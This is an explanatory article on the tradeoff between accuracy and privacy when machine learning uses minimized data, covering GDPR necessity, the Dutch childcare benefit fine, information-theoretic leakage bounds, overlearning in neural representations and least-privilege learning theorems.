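# The tradeoff between accuracy and privacy when machine learning uses reduced data

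## What do data minimization, utility and privacy mean here?

Data minimization is the principle that an organization should limit the personal data it collects and keeps to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the principle's use in machine learning, traces it to data protection laws in the European Union, California and Brazil. The principle is hard to follow in machine learning because taking data away can make a model worse.

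Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop a disease. If it collects every fact it can get about every patient, its predictions are as good as those facts allow, but a thief who copies the files learns everything in them. If it collects nothing, the thief gets nothing, but the hospital can only make the same guess for every patient. There are many ways to collect less data between these extremes, and some are much better than others. Dropping a column from a table may remove a serious privacy risk without reducing accuracy, or it may ruin the predictions without protecting anyone, depending on the column.

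Utility is how well a model trained on the reduced data does its intended task. Privacy risk is how well an attacker who obtains the reduced data, or the model, can learn about the people in the data.

### Records, labels and the letters X, Y, S and Z

A record holds the facts about one person, such as age, postcode and blood pressure, and each kind of fact is an attribute. The label is the answer the model should give for that person, here whether the patient has the disease. A classifier is a model that takes a record and returns one label from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels of a set of example records, called the training data. Programmers then try the classifier on test data, which are labelled records not used in training. The share of test records it gets right is its accuracy, the usual measure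 of utility. Accuracy on the training data would overstate how well the classifier works on new records, because it may have memorized the training labels.

X is a person's full record and Y is the label. Minimization applies a rule g to X to produce a reduced record, Z = g(X), and an algorithm that chooses g is a minimizer. S is a sensitive attribute, a fact about the person that Z should not reveal. The classifier predicts Y from Z, and an attacker who obtains Z tries to infer S from it. Utility and privacy conflict because the classifier and the attacker both use Z.

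S does not have to be a column of X. For example, a hospital may never ask about smoking but still hold lung measurements that let an attacker guess whether a patient smokes. An attacker with no data can often be right by guessing the most common value of S, so leakage measures only how much Z improves on that guess.

Using a single S is a simplification. EU law treats any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, including age and postcode as well as diagnosis. In *From Principle to Practice*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023) therefore assume an attacker who tries to recover every personal attribute in the record.

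### Fewer people, or less about each

The four patients below are invented. The hospital has reduced each full record X to a shorter record Z.

| Patient | X: age, postcode, smoker | Z: age range, smoker | Y: disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 34, 8001, no | 30–39, no | no |
| Bram | 38, 8004, yes | 30–39, yes | no |
| Clara | 61, 8001, yes | 60–69, yes | yes |
| David | 67, 8006, no | 60–69, no | yes |

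Horizontal minimization keeps the records of fewer people. If the hospital deletes Bram's and David's records, no one can steal their data from it, but Anna and Clara are as exposed as before. Vertical minimization keeps everyone but holds less about each person. The step from X to Z does this with two methods. Suppression removes a value or a whole attribute, as with the postcode. Generalization replaces an exact value with a coarser one, as with the ages. (Machine-learning researchers also use "generalization" to mean a model's performance on new data.) Suppression is the limiting case of generalization, because a range wide enough to hold every possible age reveals no more than a blank.

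In this table the age range alone separates the sick from the healthy, so dropping the smoking column too would not reduce accuracy. A neighbour who knows that Clara is in her early sixties and smokes can still pick out her row in Z, but without the smoking column her row would look the same as David's. A neighbour who sees the labels would still learn that she is ill, because both Clara and David are.

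Staab and colleagues have shifted their emphasis on the value of horizontal minimization. In 2023 they argued that it is unsuitable for many privacy concerns because it does not protect the people whose records stay. In their 2025 survey they still accept this point about individuals, but they say the method lowers risk across a population and treat the two approaches as complementary. No refinement of horizontal minimization can remove the need for new patients' records once the model is in use, because the hospital cannot make a prediction for a patient without that patient's record.

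The survey also covers reductions that fit neither method in the table. A patient's device can perturb a value by adding random noise, or software can turn the whole record into a form that people cannot read, such as encrypted text or a string of numbers that a neural network computes from the record.

### What "purpose" becomes when the purpose is a prediction

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR; European Parliament and Council, 2016) allows organizations to collect personal data only for purposes that are "specified, explicit and legitimate". Article 5(1)(c), the data minimization rule, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. An organization must therefore specify its purposes before anyone can judge which data are necessary.

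In their 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues take the purpose of collecting data for machine learning to be an accurate model for a specific task, such as a medical diagnosis. This makes the legal term "necessary" testable, because an attribute is necessary to the extent that accuracy drops without it. An organization that wants to record citizenship, for example, has to justify doing so by how much it improves the model. Staab and colleagues also mention the Norwegian tax authority, which reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for a system that detects errors in tax returns.

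The translation is imperfect because "necessary" reads like a yes-or-no condition, while accuracy falls gradually, and the regulation doesn't specify how much loss an organization must accept. The organization also needs data twice, first to train the model and then for each person it makes a prediction about. In a system that runs for years, the second collection is usually larger.

### The Dutch childcare benefit fine

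A Dutch case illustrates an argument about necessity. According to Staab and colleagues (2023), the tax agency recorded applicants' citizenship for a model that detected fraud in childcare benefits, although a simpler fact, whether the applicant was a resident, would have achieved the same utility. They say this mistake cost the agency 2.75 million euros. The amount is correct, but the regulator's reasoning was different from theirs.

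In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the Minister of Finance, who is responsible for the benefits office, for three separate uses of nationality. The fine was 750,000 euros for the first use and one million euros for each of the other two.

The first is the clearest example of unnecessary data. An applicant for the benefit must be Dutch or a foreigner living lawfully in the Netherlands. Dutch citizens meet this requirement whether or not they have a second nationality, so the office could have deleted their second nationalities without affecting its decisions about who was entitled. But it kept them on file until June 2020. In May 2018 its system listed 1.4 million people with more than one nationality, though the tax administration could not tell how many of them were Dutch.

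The second use was in a self-learning algorithm that scored all applications each month on dozens of indicators. Staff checked the hundred with the highest risk scores by hand. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, a single yes or no that is already about as coarse as data can be. The regulator objected that the indicator made the wrong distinction, because "not Dutch" covered both people who could qualify and people who could not. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation report of July 2020, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, explains that EU citizens could qualify only if they were registered with a Dutch municipality, and citizens of other countries only if they had a valid residence permit.

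The regulator proposed an indicator that would be true for all Dutch nationals, for EU citizens with a registration and for others with a permit, which is more complicated than "resident or not". To compute it, the office must look up nationality and, for foreigners, a registration or permit as well. It therefore needs more data than nationality alone, even though the model receives only a yes or no. The claim of equal utility is also untested. The regulator expected the new indicator to predict entitlement better, based on the eligibility rules, but the office had never used such an indicator, so there were no two models to compare.

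In the third use, staff looked up nationality when they searched for organized fraud. They requested it in all 213 such queries they ran between May 2018 and February 2019. The regulator found no evidence in the results that nationality was relevant. In an earlier search on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality, the office's own memo recorded no link between nationality and abuse.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based the fine on the duty to process data lawfully and fairly, and on the rule that a public body may process only what its task makes necessary, rather than on Article 5(1)(c). It asked whether a less intrusive means would have served the same goal, which is close to asking whether the data had been minimized. *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a short notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, does connect the case to data minimization. But the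 regulator raised two of the three amounts that make up the fine because it found the processing discriminatory, so the total is a poor guide to what an organization would be fined for surplus data alone.

### Where an attacker may stand

Reducing a record helps privacy only if it happens before the attacker sees the record. The 2025 survey by Staab and colleagues gives the example of a hospital that hires a cloud provider because it lacks the computers to train a model.

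Patients supply data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. Patients or their devices may withhold or blur some of it first. The hospital then merges or drops measurements, removes names and other direct identifiers, and may store a copy for later. The cloud provider trains the model on the data it receives. A new patient's data takes the same route, and the cloud provider returns a risk score to the hospital, which may pass it on to the patient. An attacker can break in at six points along this route.

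| Position | What the attacker obtains | A measure that helps there |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Training data as patients hand it over | Patients give an age range, never an exact age |
| A2 | Training data after the hospital has prepared it | The hospital drops columns before sending |
| A3 | A new patient's data as the patient submits it | The form asks fewer questions |
| A4 | A new patient's data on its way to the cloud | The hospital drops columns here too |
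| A5 | The hospital's stored copy | The hospital deletes the originals and keeps only reduced records |
| A6 | The trained model | The provider adds noise during training |

The attacker at A1 may be an eavesdropper or the hospital itself. The survey treats the two alike, since both see the same data.

The attacks an attacker can attempt depend on the attacker's position. Reconstruction recovers original values from reduced data, such as Clara's exact age from the range 60–69. Re-identification matches a reduced record to a known person, as the neighbour did with Clara's row. Membership inference determines whether a person's record was in the training data, which reveals a member's diagnosis if all the training records came from patients with one illness. Reconstruction and re-identification are the natural attacks on data at A1 to A5, and membership inference is a standard attack on a model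 at A6.

A protection applied at one stage tends to cover later stages, but it does not cover earlier ones. If Clara only ever reports "60–69", her exact age is missing from the hospital's store, the cloud and the model. Differential privacy, in its central form, adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. That protects only against an attacker at A6, because the hospital has already collected every record in full.

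Even the downstream rule has exceptions. With fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, patients can send records that neither the hospital nor the cloud can read, which blocks attackers at A1 and A3. But ideal training on encrypted records produces the same model as training on the plain records, so an attacker at A6 learns as much as before. In federated learning, each patient's device trains on its own data and sends only model updates, so the raw training records stay on the device. But researchers have extracted whole training examples from such updates, and the method doesn't protect a new patient who sends data to the cloud for a prediction.

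Privacy risk depends on the kind of attack as well as where it happens. Differential privacy's guarantee covers membership inference, but Staab and colleagues warn in their survey that it does not extend to attribute reconstruction. A measure that reduces risk at one point can also raise it at another. For example, differentially private training needs more records to reach a given accuracy. If a hospital recruits extra patients to recover the lost accuracy, its model is safer to release, but more people's files are exposed to an attacker at A1, A2 or A5.

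## Why does hiding one sensitive attribute cost accuracy?

A minimizer that hides S may also remove facts the classifier needs. The amount of accuracy lost depends on how S and the label Y are related in the full record X. Hiding S doesn't reduce accuracy if the facts that predict Y are unrelated to S, but it ruins the prediction if Y and S are almost the same fact. Information theory gives a way to calculate the loss for cases in between.

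### Measuring what Z reveals

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a fact that everyone already knows has an entropy of zero. H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who has seen Z. The mutual information between S and Z is the uncertainty that Z removes:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = Σ p(s,z) log₂ [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ]

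The sum runs over every pair of values s and z, and p is their probability. Mutual information is zero only when S and Z are independent, so seeing Z doesn't change anyone's estimate of S. It reaches its maximum, H(S), when Z fully determines S.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, so H(S) is one bit. A lung measurement Z splits the patients into two equal groups, with 90% smokers in one and 10% in the other. Once Z is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about smoking remain, so Z leaks 0.53 bits. The same formula with Y in place of S gives I(Y;Z), the information Z keeps about the label.

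### Why a reduced record cannot reveal more

The minimizer computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some random noise that has nothing to do with Y or S. A theorem called the data processing inequality then guarantees that I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X) and I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). The proof splits the information that X and Z jointly hold about S in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because Z adds only noise for someone who already has X. That leaves I(S;X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z). The last term is the information about S that the reduction removed, and it cannot be negative. The same argument works for Y.

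Accuracy follows the same rule for a simpler reason. Anyone who holds X can compute Z and then apply whatever classifier works best on Z, so the best classifier on X is at least as accurate as the best one on Z. The same is true of the attacker. Each further reduction therefore lowers the best achievable accuracy and the leakage or leaves them level. (The rule concerns the best possible classifier. One trained on a few hundred records may improve when someone drops a useless column, because it has less noise to memorize.)

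Nothing in the inequality forces the two quantities to fall together, and a good minimizer exploits that.

### Four values and two ways to merge them

Let X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so that H(X) is two bits. S is "yes" when X is 1 or 2 and "no" when X is 3 or 4. The minimizer may merge values of X into groups, so that Z shows only which group X belongs to.

| Z distinguishes | I(X;Z) | I(S;Z) | Best accuracy if Y is odd or even | Best accuracy if Y equals S |
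|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| {1,2} from {3,4} | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| {1,3} from {2,4} | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% | 50% |
| nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

Both merges produce a record with two possible values and keep one bit about X, but the first reveals S completely to an attacker and the second reveals nothing about it. If the label is whether X is odd or even, the second merge hides S without reducing accuracy, while the first gives the classifier no information about the label. If the label equals S, then I(Y;Z) and I(S;Z) are the same number, so any information the record keeps about the label leaks S by the same amount.

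Horizontal minimization leaks an amount between those of the two merges. If the hospital blanks half of the records at random, it also keeps one bit per person on average, and it leaks half a bit. A badly chosen merge is therefore worse for privacy than blanking records at random.

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, proved a general limit that explains the table:

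I(S;Z) ≥ I(X;Z) − H(X|S)

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the record that remains once S is known. A minimizer can keep at most that many bits about X without leaking information about S. In the example the limit is one bit, and the second merge reaches it. Each additional bit kept about X leaks one bit about S. If the minimizer reveals the full X for a random half of the people and only whether X is odd or even for the rest, it keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5.

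The allowance is zero when S determines the whole record, as it does if the designer wants to protect every attribute. Every bit that Z keeps about X is then a bit of leakage about S.

### The privacy funnel

With four values, a person can find the best merge by eye. Real records have far too many combinations, so Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, turned the search into an optimization problem:

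minimize I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ R

The minimizer sets p(z|x), the probability that record x becomes reduced value z. A merge is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. R is the amount of information about X that the reduced data must retain.

The privacy funnel is hard to solve because it is not convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a search that keeps improving cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With R = 1 in the example, suppose one rule writes "a" for odd values and "b" for even ones, and another rule swaps the letters. Each rule keeps one bit, so both are permitted. But if the minimizer tosses a coin for each record to pick a rule and does not save the result, "a" and "b" are equally likely for every X. Z then keeps nothing about X, so the blend violates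 the constraint.

The rules that achieve the lowest leakage are hard to find, but the curve of lowest leakage against R is convex, as Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) explain in *Bottleneck Problems*. Given two solutions, we can reach any point on the line between them by tossing a weighted coin to choose which one to use and releasing the result of the toss along with Z.

Makhdoumi and colleagues' answer is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time without looking ahead:

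1. Start with Z = X, so that every value is separate.
2. List the pairs of values whose merger would keep I(X;Z) at R or above.
3. Merge the pair on the list that reduces I(S;Z) most.
4. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the list is empty.

In the example with R = 1, merging 1 with 2 would not reduce leakage, since both mean that S is "yes". Merging 1 with 3 reduces it from 1 bit to 0.5. The algorithm can then merge 2 with 4, which brings leakage to zero and leaves exactly one bit about X. It stops there because any further merger would break the constraint. In this example the result is optimal, but Makhdoumi and colleagues guarantee only that each step is the best one available. The algorithm also considers only merges, not random rules.

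They tested it on a sample of the 1994 US census. S was a person's age group and whether their income exceeded $50,000. X was their age group, gender and level of education, which have 56 possible combinations. Age group is in both, so some leakage is unavoidable at high R. Gender and education have only eight combinations, so the allowance H(X|S) is at most three bits. The researchers also ran the algorithm in reverse to find the merges that leak the most for the same R. The gap between the two curves shows how much more a careless designer could leak about S without gaining any information about X.

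Minimizing mutual information also limits attackers who pursue other goals. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved that if an attacker's loss from a wrong inference never exceeds L, seeing Z can reduce the expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(S;Z), where I is measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The guarantee is weak unless leakage is very small. For an attacker who guesses S, the bound at 0.01 nats of leakage still allows accuracy to rise by as much as 28 percentage points.

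The funnel is also weaker when the hospital knows what it wants to predict, because it counts every bit about X equally. In the example, merging 1 with 4 reduces leakage as much as merging 1 with 3, so the algorithm may choose either. If it merges 1 with 4, it then merges 2 with 3. Leakage is again zero and one bit about X again survives, but a classifier can do no better than chance at telling odd from even. Replacing the constraint with I(Y;Z) ≥ R fixes this, because only information about the label then counts. The original version suits an organization that publishes data for uses it cannot foresee.

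### When zero leakage still leaves useful data

Researchers say a release Z has perfect privacy when I(S;Z) = 0. A blank record meets this condition, but a useful Z must also depend on X. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) uses an exact test for whether such a Z exists. Each column of the matrix P(S|X) lists the probabilities of the values of S for one value of X. A useful Z with zero leakage exists exactly when these columns are linearly dependent.

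Each value of Z changes the mix of records an attacker has to consider. If the columns are dependent, some change in the mix leaves the probabilities of S the same, and the minimizer can reveal that change safely. In the four-value example, making odd values more likely and even ones less likely does not change the probabilities of S. The columns are always dependent when a record has more possible values than S, because there are then more columns than rows. If a record has only two possible values, the columns are dependent only when the record is unrelated to S.

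Rassouli and Gündüz give an example in which no merge of whole values hides S, but a random rule can. X has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and S is "yes" for 30%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the people with those values, respectively. The share of "yes" in the whole population is 46.25%. The rule gives one code to everyone with value 3 and a few people with value 1, which lowers the share of "yes" from 50% to 46.25%. It gives a second code to everyone with value 4 and a few people with value 2, which raises the share from 40% to 46.25%. The remaining people with values 1 and 2 get a third code, and their share is also 46.25%. An attacker therefore learns nothing about S from any code, yet the codes keep about 0.9 of the 1.75 bits of information in X. Finding the best such rule is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

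The allowance H(X|S) in this case is about 1.6 bits, well above the 0.9 that the best rule achieves. Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, worked out when a minimizer can use the whole allowance with no leakage. For this to be possible, any record x that can occur under two values of S must be equally likely under both. This condition is also sufficient when S or X has only two values. The four-value example meets it, since no record occurs under both values of S. Rassouli and Gündüz's case does not, because 32% of the people with S = "yes" have value 1, compared with 65% of the others.

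For larger problems the condition is not enough. Coban and colleagues proved that deciding the question is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of values of S but only polynomially with the number of values of X, which helps a hospital that wants to hide one attribute with a few possible values in a detailed record.

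Other work extends these results. *On Privacy Mechanism Design Under a Bounded α-Lift Leakage Constraint with χ²-Utility* (2026) arrives at the same test of linear dependence using different measures of utility and leakage. This is expected because any sensible measure of leakage is zero when S and Z are independent. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) lets a designer require zero leakage for some released values and allow a little for others.

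In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) add a prediction task. They maximize the information the reduced data keeps about the label, I(Y;Z), while holding its information about the sensitive attribute, I(S;Z), at zero and capping its total information about the record, I(X;Z). Their test case has the structure of the four-value example, with a label that is positive for 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% of the people with values 1 to 4. The full record holds only 0.050 bits about this label. Recording only whether a person's value is in {1,3} or {2,4} keeps 0.039 bits, or 78%, and reveals nothing about the sensitive attribute. Zhong and colleagues likewise found only a moderate loss compared with methods that ignore privacy.

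Accuracy does not fall in the test case. A negative label is more likely for all four values, so the best classifier always predicts "negative" and is right 75% of the time, whether it is given X, Z or nothing. Information about Y can therefore be lost without affecting accuracy, the usual measure of utility.

Two conditions limit perfect privacy in practice. First, the rules depend on the exact probabilities that link S to X, which an organization has to estimate from data, and a rule built on slightly wrong estimates leaks slightly. Second, perfect privacy can be useless for continuous measurements. Rassouli and Gündüz showed that if S and X are correlated and follow a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, no rule applied to X alone can keep anything useful with zero leakage. Adding heavy Gaussian noise then leaks a share of the surviving information roughly equal to the square of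 the correlation, according to Asoodeh and Calmon's formula, or about a quarter when the correlation is 0.5. A minimizer that sees both S and X can do better by subtracting the part of X that S predicts and releasing the remainder, but the hospital would then have to ask about smoking in order to hide it.

### How much leakage an accurate classifier forces

Mutual information shows when a conflict exists, but not how many wrong predictions a hospital must accept. When Y and S are both yes-or-no facts, a short argument is enough to find that number.

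Let r₁ be the share of people with S = "yes" whose label is positive, and r₀ the share among people with S = "no". D is the difference between these two rates. The classifier gives a positive answer to shares q₁ and q₀ of the same groups, and its error rates in them are e₁ and e₀. The triangle inequality states that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

D = |r₁ − r₀| ≤ |r₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − r₀|

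The first and last terms on the right are at most e₁ and e₀, because the classifier's count of positives can differ from the true count only through wrong answers. For the middle term, consider an attacker who guesses S = "yes" whenever the classifier's answer is positive. This attacker has a true positive rate of q₁ and a false positive rate of q₀. Let d be the largest difference between these two rates that any attacker can achieve with Z. The middle term cannot exceed d, and therefore

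e₀ + e₁ ≥ D − d

Suppose 20% of non-smokers and 70% of smokers have a disease, so D is 0.5, and the two groups are equally large. If the hospital wants an average error of 10%, the two groups' error rates sum to 0.2, so d must be at least 0.3. With equal groups, the best attacker's accuracy is (1 + d)/2. Someone who obtains Z can therefore tell who smokes at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the hospital allows no leakage, the average error is at least 25%.

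No bound that uses only D and d can be better at either end of this range. A Z that contains only the true label allows perfect predictions and gives d = D. At the other end, if the label in the four-value example is positive only for X = 1, then D = 0.5. A Z that only separates {1,3} from {2,4} leaks nothing, and the best classifier using it is right 75% of the time, which is the highest accuracy the bound allows.

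Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a bound by the same route with a different yardstick. They measure the gap between the groups' labels with the Jensen–Shannon divergence J, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Their result is

e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√J − √d)², provided that d ≤ J

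For rates of 0.2 and 0.7, J is 0.19. The table compares the lowest sum of error rates that each bound permits.

| Attacker's advantage d | D − d | Bound of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | no limit |

Their bound would allow an average error of 0.1 with no leakage at all, which the simpler argument rules out. Their bound is weaker at other rates too. For yes-or-no labels, J never exceeds D, so D − d is always at least twice as large as their bound where theirs applies. Their result proves only that a tradeoff exists and greatly understates its size, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as a precise account of the tradeoff. The tradeoff also appeared in their experiments, where none of the nine ways of preparing data, including several trained minimizers, gave both full accuracy and full protection.

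Even the stronger bound can fail to reflect a conflict between accuracy and privacy. If smokers and non-smokers fall ill at the same rate, D is zero and the bound permits perfect accuracy without leakage. But if the record predicts illness well for smokers and poorly for non-smokers, the best classifier will give positive answers to the two groups at different rates, which leaks S.

Both bounds add the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If only one patient in a hundred smokes, a classifier can satisfy e₀ + e₁ = 0.5 by classifying every non-smoker correctly and misclassifying half of the smokers. Its overall error is then half a percent, so a hospital that checks only overall accuracy would conclude that hiding S had barely reduced accuracy.

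## Can data be cut to only what the task needs?

The bounds in the last section cover one attribute that the hospital names in advance, but an attacker may want a different one. A hospital that hides whether a patient smokes may still send the cloud provider enough to work out the patient's ethnicity or drinking habits. A stronger aim is to send data that serve the task and reveal nothing else. Researchers call this least-privilege learning, after the computer security rule that a program should have only the access rights its job requires. It is almost a literal reading of the legal duty to keep only the data a purpose needs.

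Neural networks seemed to offer a way to cut data to what the task needs. A network processes a record in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called a representation of the record. A patient's phone can run the first layers and send only the resulting representation, which is the reduced record Z, to the cloud, which runs the rest. Because training shapes the representation for one task, a designer might expect it to contain little that the task doesn't need.

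### Models that learn more than their task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested this expectation on seven datasets. They trained a network for a simple task and gave an attacker Z, the network's last hidden representation of each test record. The attacker also had labelled examples, half as many as the training data, and used them to train a second network to infer the sensitive attribute from Z. Song and Shmatikov then repeated the attack on networks trained with censoring, here a penalty on information about the attribute and about the record as a whole. The table gives four of their results.

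| Task | Sensitive attribute | Attacker without Z | Attacker with Z | Attacker with censored Z | Task accuracy, before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4%, 88.2% |
| Gender from a face | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 10.6% | 98.8%, 97.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 2.3% | 91.4%, 89.8% |
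| Mortality risk from health records | Age range | 16.0% | 32.5% | 26.6% | 84.3%, 82.6% |

Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. They argue that the labels cannot explain it, because the task and the attribute are almost unrelated in their data. They report an association of 0.044 between gender and identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure must be wrong, because a person's identity determines their gender label, which makes the association 1. The labels still cannot explain the result, because knowing someone's gender can at most double the chance of guessing who they are, from 1.4% to 2.8%, and the attacker guessed correctly 33.7% of the time.

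A network can reveal an attribute that never varied in its training data. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, the attacker still inferred the race of new faces about 61% to 62% of the time. No known censoring method can remove such an attribute, because censoring needs examples of it. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that some tasks need general features that are also useful for other tasks. They support this with their finding that the lower layers of a gender classifier closely resemble those of a race classifier.

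They also concluded that censoring cannot suppress what a model overlearns, but their figures are more mixed. When the attacker tried to infer scene type, censoring reduced its success to near chance and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.6 points. An attack they designed to undo the censoring raised the attacker's success only to 3.1%. On tweets, however, training the network against a simulated attacker reduced its accuracy at predicting the writer's age from 76.2% to 58.0%, while the attacker's success at identifying the writer fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%.

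Current medical models also reveal information they weren't trained to reveal. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five public networks that turn brain scans into reusable representations. An attacker could infer a patient's recorded sex with up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, and could match a scan to another of the same patient up to 99% of the time. The 99% figure comes from a dataset of only 69 patients with several scans each, so matching would be harder in a large hospital. Most of these networks are also built for general use, which makes them a weaker test of least privilege than a network trained for one task.

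### What the label itself gives away

A provider that returns a diagnosis learns the diagnosis and can infer other facts from it. Suppose again that half of the patients smoke and that 70% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a disease. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess "smoker" for the sick and "non-smoker" for the healthy, and will be right 75% of the time instead of 50%. No minimizer can prevent this if the provider must learn the correct diagnosis.

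Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this the fundamental leakage of a task. In a set of face photographs, they found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "Attractive" and "Male", so someone who asks a service to rate their looks also reveals something about their gender, which they may not expect.

To define least privilege, Stadler and colleagues therefore count only what an attacker gains beyond the label. They measure the gain as a ratio of success rates, on a logarithmic scale:

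I∞(S;Z|Y) = log₂ ( Pr[attacker guesses S from Z and Y] / Pr[attacker guesses S from Y] )

The attacker always makes the best possible guess. If Z lets the attacker identify smokers 90% of the time, the gain over the diagnosis alone is log₂(0.90/0.75), or 0.26 bits. Z satisfies the least-privilege condition with parameter γ if this gain is at most γ for every attribute S, including attributes nobody has recorded, so no attacker's success rises by more than a factor of 2^γ. With γ = 0, Z reveals nothing beyond the label.

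### The two theorems

Stadler and colleagues measure utility on the same scale, as the logarithm of the ratio of the classifier's accuracy with Z to its accuracy when it always gives the most common label. They assume that every label has positive probability for every record (p(y|x) > 0). In the hospital, this means no set of measurements makes the disease certain or impossible.

Their first theorem compares an attacker who has Z with one who has nothing, and it requires protection for every attribute except the label. If the utility of Z exceeds γ, Z leaks more about some other attribute than the limit of γ allows. That attribute can be nearly a copy of the label, differing from it for one person in a million, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

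The second theorem closes that loophole by giving the attacker the label in advance. Z still cannot satisfy the least-privilege condition with parameter γ if its utility exceeds γ. If Z raises the accuracy of predicting the label from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, its utility is log₂(0.9/0.5) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. For some attribute, Z then multiplies the success of an attacker who already knows the label by about 1.8 or more. Both theorems also hold when mutual information, I(Y;Z), measures the utility.

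The three-step proof in the paper's appendix uses maximal leakage, which is the largest gain that Z gives an attacker for any attribute, including attributes that depend partly on chance. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) named this quantity in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*.

1. Maximal leakage equals log₂ Σ max p(z|x). For each reduced value z, take the probability that the record most likely to produce z does so, add these up over all z, and take the logarithm. In the four-value example of the last section, the merge that separates {1,3} from {2,4} gives log₂(1 + 1), or one bit. It hid S perfectly, but it doubles an attacker's success at guessing whether X is odd.
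2. The label is itself an attribute that depends on X. Its gain, which is the utility of Z, therefore cannot exceed the maximal leakage.
3. If the attacker knows that the label is y, the maximum in step 1 runs only over records that can occur with y. Under the assumption, every record can occur with every label. Knowing the label rules out no records, so the maximal leakage stays the same.

### When the label is a fixed function of the record

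The third step fails if the record determines the label, because knowing the label then rules out every record with a different one. The minimizer can compute the label and send only that. The classifier is then always right and the attacker learns nothing beyond the label, so γ is zero. Eligibility rules work this way. For example, nationality, registration and permit determine whether an applicant for Dutch childcare benefit meets the residence requirement, so the classifier needs only a yes or no.

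Label noise removes the exception. If clerks occasionally tick the wrong box for every kind of applicant, any record can occur with either label. Stadler and colleagues prove that γ can then be zero only if Z is independent of X, which makes Z useless. They consider label noise normal because people often disagree about labels, such as whether a face is smiling.

### How much the guaranteed leak matters

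Even the smallest amount of noise produces the jump from no leakage to a large gain, which suggests that the gain can exaggerate the harm. For example, suppose X is yes or no with equal probability, and the recorded label Y equals X except for a small share of wrong labels. The minimizer sends Z = X, which is also the best possible prediction of Y. By the formula in step 1, the largest possible gain is a factor of 2.

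Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. An attribute S with that gain divides the people who share a label into ten groups of equal size. One group contains the wrongly labelled tenth, and the others are divided at random among the remaining nine. An attacker who knows only the label guesses a person's group correctly 10% of the time. An attacker who also has Z can tell who is wrongly labelled, and so is right about all of them and one in nine of the others, which is 20% of people overall.

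| Wrong labels | Accuracy of predicting Y from Z | Attacker's success from Y | Attacker's success from Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| none | 100% | any value | no change |

Nobody would mind if an attacker guessed these random groups. In their appendix, Stadler and colleagues construct their worst-case attribute in much the same way, by randomly dividing the people who share a common record into groups about as small as the group with the rarest record. In the example, the meaningful information that Z adds is whose label is wrong.

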